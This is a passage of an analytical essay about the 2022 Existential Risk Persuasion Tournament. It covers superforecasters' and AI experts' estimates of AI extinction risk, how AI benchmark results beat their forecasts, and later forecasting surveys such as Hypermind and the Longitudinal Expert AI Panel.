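# Whether AI risk skeptics revised their estimates after their 2022 capability forecasts were beaten

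## The 2022 tournament and its low estimates of AI extinction

People who have thought hard about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction disagree about the odds by factors of ten and more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, measured that disagreement in a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants estimated the chance of several kinds of global catastrophe. They also forecast nearer-term outcomes, such as AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The participants with the best forecasting records gave the lowest estimates of extinction from AI. They expected slower progress than the AI specialists did, and AI models then scored higher on the benchmarks than either group had forecast.

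A skeptic here is someone who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 1% or less. Whether the skeptics had reason to revise their estimates after AI progress outpaced their 2022 forecasts depends on how much those estimates rested on the belief that dangerous AI was far off.

### Who took part, and how

Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at the institute, traced the idea to 2021 in a podcast interview, *#200*, by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his own odds for various catastrophes in his book *The Precipice*, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made such risks feel more real. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for a large, systematic set of forecasts to compare with Ord's and found none.

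The tournament's organizers wanted two kinds of people. One was superforecasters, who have top records of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, one of several research teams that competed to forecast the same set of events. The questions in those competitions looked ahead from a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). Karger's examples are who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether a certain country would see protests. Accuracy on such questions is a real track record, but it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented event in a technical field eighty years ahead.

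The other participants were domain experts, whom the institute recruited for their knowledge of AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk or climate change. The institute wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants sorted the experts from the rest. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. It leaned toward effective altruism, a movement in which AI extinction is a common worry. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. (Readers discussed these figures, which come from the full report, under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.) Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, so the superforecasters' estimates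 might have been even lower with those three included.

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these numbers, but her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI extinction question, so there must have been more than 80.

The tournament ran from June through October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words by Karger's count. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risks,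 which had deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random subset of 45 shorter-range questions and could answer more.

The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For questions too distant for such bonuses, such as those about 2100, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money for predicting those groups well. The hope is that predicting a careful group's answers requires much the same thinking as predicting the truth. Karger and his collaborators had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. People paid for predicting superforecasters did about as well as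 people paid for predicting the truth, and both did better than people with no such incentive.

The headline risk figures are the participants' own estimates, which earned them nothing directly. Hadshar reports that within both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates, and the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. Their better scores might reflect better judgment. They might also reflect a small social circle whose members know each other's views, since the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

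Persuasion had its own prizes. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash.

### The estimates

The organizers defined the outcomes at length. Extinction from AI meant that AI causes human extinction or cuts the world's population below 5,000. An AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. These are the medians at the end of the tournament:

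| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, so half of them gave that figure or more. The labels "superforecaster" and "skeptic" therefore overlap but are not interchangeable. The median also summarizes a group's answers, so there is no individual's reasoning behind it to check.

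The superforecasters still considered AI the largest source of extinction risk among the specific causes in the tournament, about five times as likely as nuclear war, which they put at 0.074%. For catastrophe, they ranked nuclear weapons above AI, at 4%. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the biggest share.

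The two groups gave virtually identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Those risks have a usable historical record. Estimates for risks without one seem to reflect something more general, since participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

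The ordering of the superforecasters' and experts' estimates looks more reliable than exact figures such as 0.38%. In a side experiment Karger described, several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. The institute then showed the same people a list of known small probabilities and asked again, and their median fell to one in 30 million. At the time of the 2024 interview, nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. People used to working with probabilities would presumably change their answers less, but how much less is unknown.

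### Four months of argument

Debate only partly closed the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. In the private first stage, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Both medians fell, so none of the narrowing came from the typical superforecaster moving toward the experts' view.

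Even the experts' drop is hard to interpret. Karger pointed out that participants were talking to each other and watching the same news, which undermines the usual test of statistical significance. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the results in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, and concluded that "neither side materially moved the other's views."

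Karger followed the exchanges as they happened, and their quality varied widely. In some, an expert would rely on Ord's figure, a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two would repeat their arguments. In others, one person would point out a fact the other had missed, and the other would change their forecast.

Arguments barely changed the skeptics' estimates. Later events might change them more, and the tournament is a useful baseline for checking this because forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

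### Why the low group was low

Each team wrote a summary of the main arguments its members had made, and Hadshar sorted these into themes. The summaries are good evidence of which reasons forecasters gave, but not of how much weight any one forecaster put on each.

One reason for the low estimates was the slow-progress premise, the belief that AI able to threaten humanity is far off. A team with low forecasts argued that a catastrophe this large would probably require artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across the board, and that many experts doubted current methods would lead there. One of the two main arguments for the premise was that recent gains had come largely from scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power, and that scaling might stop working before it led to anything general. "The current AI research is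 a dead end for AGI," one participant wrote. The other, which Hadshar documents from the teams' own words, was that the idea of AI had been around for about 75 years and its enthusiasts had been too optimistic for much of that time. Participants with shorter timelines were already replying in 2022 that recent progress had come faster than predicted.

Another reason for the low estimates was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. One team observed that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the wider world. It asked why an AI would bother to hunt them down. Another team compared the task to exterminating every raccoon. The usual reply was that an AI could cause extinction without aiming to. For example, it might reduce the oxygen in the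 atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and people would die as a side effect.

This logistical argument is a strong one against extinction specifically, but it explains less of the disagreement than its prominence suggests. AI would not need to reach remote villages to kill a tenth of humanity, yet the AI experts' estimate for that outcome was still between five and six times the superforecasters', so most of the gap does not depend on the logistical argument.

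Skeptical participants also expected that people would see the danger coming, regulate AI and keep it away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems. If that failed, they expected militaries to fight back. They added that AI safety research was growing and that AI might itself help with defense. The opposing camp thought that people would hand control to AI because doing so would be much more efficient, and that safety research was falling behind AI development.

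Finally, some forecasters reasoned from base rates, or how often similar events have happened before. Nothing has ever killed nearly all of humanity, and one team thought the probability was very low even on a generous reading of the historical record. Base rates are a natural starting point for people with a superforecaster's training, and they served them well on elections, but it is hard to decide which past events are comparable to AI extinction.

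Some of these reasons depend more on the pace of progress than others. The Sahara is the same size whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2080. But laws take years to write, so a forecaster who trusted regulators may have been implicitly assuming slow progress a second time.

### How slow was slow?

The institute asked when a single AI system would first be able to do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to trip it up, answer questions well across diverse fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' median as 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. Debate narrowed the spread of the superforecasters'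 answers by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

A second question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his writing on superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% for 2030, 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100, while the AI experts put it at 9%, 46% and 87%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the 2030 version as still open. People quote its 1% and 9% as a test of the two groups, but only five AI experts answered it.

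The same forecasters sounded much more doubtful about AGI when the institute surveyed them after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. This survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transform the world about as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070, and the median AI expert 20%. Their median estimates were 3.8% and 15% for a year by 2070 in which the world economy exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The difference comes partly from the definitions and partly from inconsistency, which Hadshar acknowledges. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

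This matters a good deal for the slow-progress premise. If the Bostrom answers are right, the typical superforecaster thought AGI would probably arrive this century and that humanity would almost certainly survive it. The expectation that AGI would arrive late could then explain only a small part of why the extinction estimate was as low as 0.38%. If the 13% figure is right instead, that expectation could explain much more. We cannot tell from the medians which is right, partly because around 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 88 answered the extinction question.

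### The question the tournament left

A premise is load-bearing if the conclusion would change greatly without it. Suppose a woman decides not to buy a house because the roof leaks and because it costs twice what she can afford. If the seller fixes the roof and she still doesn't buy, she isn't being stubborn, because the price was the load-bearing reason. If she could have afforded the house all along, the repair should have changed her mind, and she would have some explaining to do if she still refused.

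In 2022, the skeptics gave slow AI progress as one of several reasons for their low estimates of extinction risk. AI then advanced much faster than they had forecast. Given their stated views, how much should those estimates have risen?

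## How far the 2022 benchmark forecasts missed

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament questions that had answers by then. Four were about AI capabilities. Three of these covered scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI beat the expectations of both the superforecasters and the domain experts on all four, though the experts came close on QuALITY. Each time, the superforecasters had given the actual result less than half the probability that the experts gave it.

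### What the questions measured

MATH is a set of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Models must produce their own answers rather than choose from options. When researchers introduced the benchmark in January 2021, the best model got about 7% right. They wrote that scores were rising very slowly with model size, and that on this trend substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as bigger models. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. They had one hour for 20 problems and did all calculations by hand. One reader of the article went through the problems and judged that many, perhaps most, need only routine use of a formula. The label "contest mathematics" therefore makes MATH sound harder than it is, but forecasters in 2022 could also look at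 the problems.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, with questions from sources such as practice tests for graduate school. Guessing earns about 25%, which is roughly what most models scored when the benchmark appeared in September 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%. Specialists each answering in their own field would score 89.8%. By June 2022 the best model had reached 68%.

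QuALITY tests whether a model can follow a long text by asking multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Its hard subset is meant to be too difficult for a reader who only skims. A question about the hard subset on the forecasting site Metaculus uses "SAT-style" scoring, which deducts marks for wrong answers so that guessing gains nothing on average.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the top mathematics competition for high-school students, who write full proofs for six problems over two days. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the July 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet achieved a gold-medal score. AI systems did so that month.

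### Whether the forecasters knew about Minerva

On 29 June 2022, as the tournament was getting under way, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It scored 50.3% on MATH. The best published score until then was about 7%, so almost all the progress of eighteen months came from one paper. A forecaster who had missed it would have started from a badly outdated score.

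Many superforecasters apparently missed Minerva at first. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023), a Berkeley machine-learning professor who had been commissioning benchmark forecasts since 2021, compared the tournament's early and late forecasts with his own. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, meaning they saw only a 5% chance of a higher score. That was less than five points above Minerva's score, and anyone who knew about Minerva would hardly have been so sure of so little progress in the next two years. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to their failure to foresee Minerva, though he allows that some may have run out of time. The AI experts' early forecasts were much higher, perhaps because more of them had seen the Minerva paper.

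By the final stage, the superforecasters had heard about Minerva's result on MATH and raised their forecasts. One participant compared Minerva's 50.3% with the 12.7% that forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest had predicted, and took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress." Forecasting closed on 31 October, four months after the Minerva paper appeared, so ignorance of the result might excuse the superforecasters' first-round forecasts on MATH but not their final ones.

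A participant commented under Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the tournament's MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Some of the progress the tournament was trying to predict had therefore probably already happened inside OpenAI.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th, somewhat above it. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was a little more accurate. These forecasts covered only two questions and looked only one year ahead, but they show that someone using public information in mid-2022 could predict roughly how much progress there would be.

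Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecast and concluded that the gains on MMLU came primarily from scaling, as he had predicted. This counts against the slow-progress premise, since one of the two main arguments for it was that scaling might be about to stop working, and scaling kept working for at least another year.

### Reading a probability off a forecast

For questions about quantities, participants in 2022 gave the values at their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster's 75th percentile is the value that they think the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below. Participants did not have to state the chance that a model would reach a particular score, such as 80% on MATH.

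Suppose a forecaster's five numbers for MATH are 50, 58, 65, 74 and 86, and the best model then scores 80. That is halfway between 74, the 75th percentile, and 86, the 95th. The simplest method, drawing a straight line between those two points, puts 80 at the 85th percentile, so the forecaster gave a 15% chance to a score of 80 or higher. If the best model had scored 90, we could say only that the forecaster gave a score that high less than a 5% chance, unless we made further assumptions.

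The percentiles in the Olympiad forecasts are years, so a result is surprising if it comes early. A forecaster whose 5th percentile was 2027 gave less than a 5% chance of gold by 2025.

Group figures are also hard to interpret, as the MATH forecasts show. According to Steinhardt, the AI experts' final forecast for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Barnett (2021), in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, had asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score before 2025, and that question resolved at 94.8%. These numbers suggest that the experts gave the result about a 5% chance, yet the institute's figure is 21.4%. Both could be right, because a few high forecasts can raise a group's average. If nine experts give an outcome 5% and a tenth gives it 80%, the average is 12.5%. Metaculus also had its own rules about which scores counted, so the tournament may have settled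 on a lower number. The institute's probabilities are useful for comparing the two groups, but they are less precise than their decimals imply.

### The size of the misses

These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
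| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts also missed, though by less than the superforecasters. On average, the experts gave what happened about a 25% chance, and the superforecasters gave it about 10%. The superforecasters' worst miss was the Olympiad, where AI reached gold before the date by which the typical superforecaster gave it a 5% chance of doing so.

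The expert column may rest on few people, because AI specialists often skipped the optional questions. Only nine answered Hadshar's question about the date of advanced AI. A superforecaster who took part in the tournament and later described it in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counted 33 superforecasters and two domain experts on a question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment. In a group that small, one well-informed or merely enthusiastic member can change the group's figure a lot.

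### The cost of the largest training run

Another forecast from 2022 looks worse than any of the four, although its outcome is harder to establish. Participants in the tournament predicted how much would be spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $35 million among the superforecasters and $60 million among experts of all kinds. The research group Epoch AI put the largest reasonable training run of 2023 at $60 million. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters' figure was already too low a year before the deadline.

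For 2030, both groups predicted costs of only about $100 million to $180 million. By mid-2023, *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written by a superforecaster, already cited an estimate of up to $150 million for Anthropic's next model. He expected a delay before anyone could prove the low forecasts wrong, because companies seldom publish these costs.

The teams had plausible reasons to expect growth to slow. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Technology companies were cutting budgets, and one team wrote that the days of easy money might be over. The same team cited recent DeepMind results suggesting that there would not be enough text to train the largest models. It concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, DeepMind's model from earlier that year. The teams seem to have given little weight to the chance that companies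 would spend far more once the models became useful.

The experts' forecast for 2030 got much worse during the debate. It fell from $10 billion to $180 million over months of discussion with people who expected less. The superforecaster who reported this drop, whose own median had been $12 billion, thought it probably meant something important but couldn't tell what. The experts would have done better to keep their original forecast. That is a reason for caution about their estimate of extinction risk, which also fell during the debate.

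Spending matters because it largely determines how fast models can grow. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into an Epoch AI model that estimates when AI will be able to do economically transformative work at a human level. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training run would grow by about 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91% from past trends. The median arrival date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input. The model is crude, and the forecasters' direct answers implied even later dates, but the comparison shows how underestimating spending growth could make transformative AI seem decades further away.

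### The rest of the accuracy report

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. A small share were about AI, and others covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve and could easily be chance.

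Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024, with median forecasts of $4.50 per kilogram from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air each year. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

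These errors rule out one simple explanation of the AI result, that superforecasters expect too little of every new technology. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts were different people in each field, but people who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly. Some of the AI experts' advantage could come from that tendency having matched events this time.

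Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The MATH question fit neither description. Assuming no change would have meant forecasting about 50%, far below the outcome. A straight line from 7% in January 2021 through Minerva's 50.3% reaches 100% in early 2024, which is a little too high but closer than most superforecasters' forecasts. A line through two points is weak evidence, especially when one paper produced the whole rise. But the superforecasters' usual caution about dramatic change, which helped them elsewhere in the tournament, made their MATH forecasts less accurate.

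The participants did have forecasting skill. An educated sample of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the third-worst of 100 participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was also roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, because separate errors partly cancel. But a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares, and nearly everyone's AI forecasts were off in the same direction.

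The superforecasters' poor showing on AI thus sits inside a respectable overall record. Which part matters more depends on the use one makes of it. Someone deciding whether to trust superforecasters in general should look at all 38 questions. For the slow-progress premise the AI questions matter most, because hydrogen prices have no bearing on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. (The institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk.)

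### Are four questions enough?

Four questions are a small sample, and these four overlap. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, and a general improvement in language models could raise all four scores, so a forecaster who underestimated it would be wrong on every question for the same reason. Forecasters' answers were also related. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later.

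A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Multiply the superforecasters' four probabilities together and the product, P, is about 1 in 32,000. That number is misleadingly dramatic, because multiplying always produces small numbers: four perfectly ordinary results, each with a 50% chance, give 1 in 16. It is fairer to ask how often a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose 10% events happen 10% of the time, and so on) would get a product at least this small. For four independent questions, the statistician Ronald Fisher's method gives

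P × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln P.

This comes to about 0.8% for the superforecasters and about 13% for the experts. If the four questions were really one question asked four times, the averages in the table, about 10% and 25%, would be a better guide.

The questions partly overlap. The experts could have been well calibrated and somewhat unlucky even if the questions were independent. The superforecasters could have been too, but only if the questions overlap heavily. The calculation treats each group as a single forecaster and measures only how surprising the results were for someone who held the group's views. A different number, the Bayes factor, measures how far the results favor one view of AI over another.

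The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% leave out other indicators of AI progress among the institute's 38 resolved questions, and a wider set of questions might make the forecasters look better. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for work on AI, analyzed a separate tournament on Metaculus and found no overall tendency to underestimate or overestimate AI progress, although Metaculus users barely beat chance there. That tournament looked at most about two years ahead and involved a different crowd, which also did better than the superforecasters on MATH and MMLU. Its results are good evidence against the idea that everyone always underestimates AI progress, but they don't change the fact that people in the 2022 tournament underestimated it on these four questions.

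### Could the scores be inflated?

Another objection is that the models' training data may have included the benchmark questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where such questions and answers circulate. A model may then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out, so its score could overstate its ability.

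Steinhardt's contest excluded any system that had trained on the test questions. The paper behind the 69.6% score on MATH also described a method that gained about ten points more, but he did not count that result because it had used forbidden data. Outsiders can enforce such a rule only when developers disclose what they trained on, and Steinhardt could not tell how much mathematics was in GPT-4's training data. Even when a system has not trained on the test questions, its score depends on which tools the rules allow. By August 2023 GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH using a tool that runs computer code, and readers of his post argued over whether that should count, since the human contests behind the benchmark ban calculators.

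Contamination does not excuse the missed forecasts. Tournament participants were predicting the scores themselves, so anyone who expected memorized answers to raise them should have predicted higher ones. But if part of the rise on MATH and MMLU came from memorization, the scores overstate how much AI's abilities improved, and a skeptic could reasonably discount part of the surprise.

The Olympiad largely avoids this problem because its questions are new every year, so the models could not have trained on those of July 2025. It was also the result that surprised both groups most. However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 questions were mostly easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and that the AI systems failed to solve the one exceptionally hard question. On that reading, the gold medal showed that the models had become more reliable but revealed no new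 ability, because AI could already solve questions of that difficulty. Someone who had followed the field closely in 2025 would have had little reason to be surprised. But this reading makes the 2022 forecasts look worse. If models could do most of the work of a gold medalist before July 2025, the ability that the superforecasters thought was many years off arrived even earlier than the medal did.

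## Whether forecasters corrected their expectations of AI progress

A forecaster who sees a model score 50% on MATH can hardly still believe that the best score is 7%, but they can still expect slow progress over the next few years. The slow-progress premise is about those years, so updating to match the latest scores doesn't weaken it unless forecasters also expect faster gains than they did before.

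### Two rounds of forecasts at Hypermind

The earliest evidence comes from the contest that Steinhardt began in August 2021. He paid Hypermind, a company that rewards its forecasters for accuracy, to collect predictions of the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two benchmarks of image and video recognition at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform tried again after their first miss, so their two sets of predictions can be compared.

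Forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence, they had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were also too low on MMLU and slightly too low on video. They overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognize images altered to fool it.

The forecasters' first miss on MATH was partly bad luck, because Google published Minerva's result right at the deadline. Without it, the best score would have been about 7%, below the forecast. But their later forecasts would have been too low even if Minerva had been slightly delayed. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%, and 52% for June 2025, though the best score on Barnett's Metaculus question had reached 94.8% by the start of that year.

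Small prizes and a software limit may partly excuse the forecasters. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. As a check on both, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, a score Minerva reached in 2022.

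In the summer of 2022 Hypermind's forecasters made new predictions for June 2023, this time knowing about Minerva. Steinhardt made his own that July:

| Benchmark and date | Hypermind's forecast | Steinhardt's median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | none | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | none | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

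Hypermind's MATH forecast for June 2023 had tripled, from 21% to 64.1%, but most of the increase reflected Minerva's score of 50.3%. Forecasters expected a gain of 14 points from that new starting point, and the actual gain was 19. On MMLU, they expected a gain of five points, and the actual gain was again 19.

The MMLU forecast was low even compared with what existing models could do. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, pointed out that Minerva did much better than the leading model, Chinchilla, on science and mathematics, which make up a third of MMLU's subjects. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would give a score of about 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for the following summer was below that. The forecasters had taken the new scores into account but still did not expect large gains.

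Steinhardt improved on his 2021 forecasting, when he had expected even less progress on MATH than Hypermind's forecasters did. For his 2022 forecast, he spent an hour working through the evidence with his research group. The best MATH score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, a pace that would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so the group assumed 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%. Listing the specific improvements researchers could still make to Minerva also gave about 71%. Steinhardt also treated his past underestimates as a reason to go higher, and he raised his forecast to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%.

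Metaculus users, the most accurate group over that year, underestimated later progress. In July 2022, their median forecast for the top score on the MATH benchmark in June 2025 was 88%, and AI passed that score before 2025 began.

It is less clear whether AI experts as a group improved. Steinhardt thought they had, since the experts in the 2022 tournament did much better than the colleagues he had talked to the year before. But he noted in *AI forecasting two years in* that experts who agree to register forecasts may be the better-informed ones. People also think harder about a formal forecast with money attached than about a casual remark.

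### Later surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys show AI researchers revising their expectations too. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The researchers expected it would be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT and then GPT-4 could do it within months.

A year later, the researchers expected more distant milestones much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between the two surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor from 2164 to 2116.

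A 13-year shift in one year is large, but the dates themselves are unreliable. Both milestones describe machines that can do what people do, yet their medians are 69 years apart, and Sarma and colleagues say that rewording the same milestone can change answers by ten to fifteen years. Some of the shift could also come from different people answering, since these are group medians. The direction of the shift is more trustworthy than its size, because forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power moved the same way.

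### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same large group of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

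The superforecasters had either finished a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Like the 2022 superforecasters, they earned the title mostly by forecasting geopolitics.

Panelists answer a new survey, or wave, roughly every month. They give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates for quantities and explain their reasoning in writing. The first three waves covered general AI progress, science, and adoption. Later waves covered AI research, robotics, the economy and security. The ninth wave asked about catastrophes, and the institute described it in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

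In the first three waves, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected slightly less progress, but the gap was much smaller than in 2022. They sometimes expected more progress than the experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the experts' median was 25%.

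The superforecasters may have caught up with the experts, but the experts in LEAP were also a different kind of group from those in 2022. The 2022 experts had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, and many had ties to effective altruism. LEAP recruited prominent academics, economists and policy staff, who may never have expected progress as fast as the 2022 experts did.

### A vote share reported as a probability

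One early LEAP result looked like a direct measure of how fast experts expected AI to advance. The institute had described three scenarios for the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In some modern homes, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional human help.
- **Moderate progress:** AI develops at a pace between the other two scenarios.
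- **Rapid progress:** AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. Critics pointed out that the answers were forecasts of how people would vote, not probabilities that the scenarios would happen.

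The two can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%,

more than twice the chance she gives to rapid progress itself.

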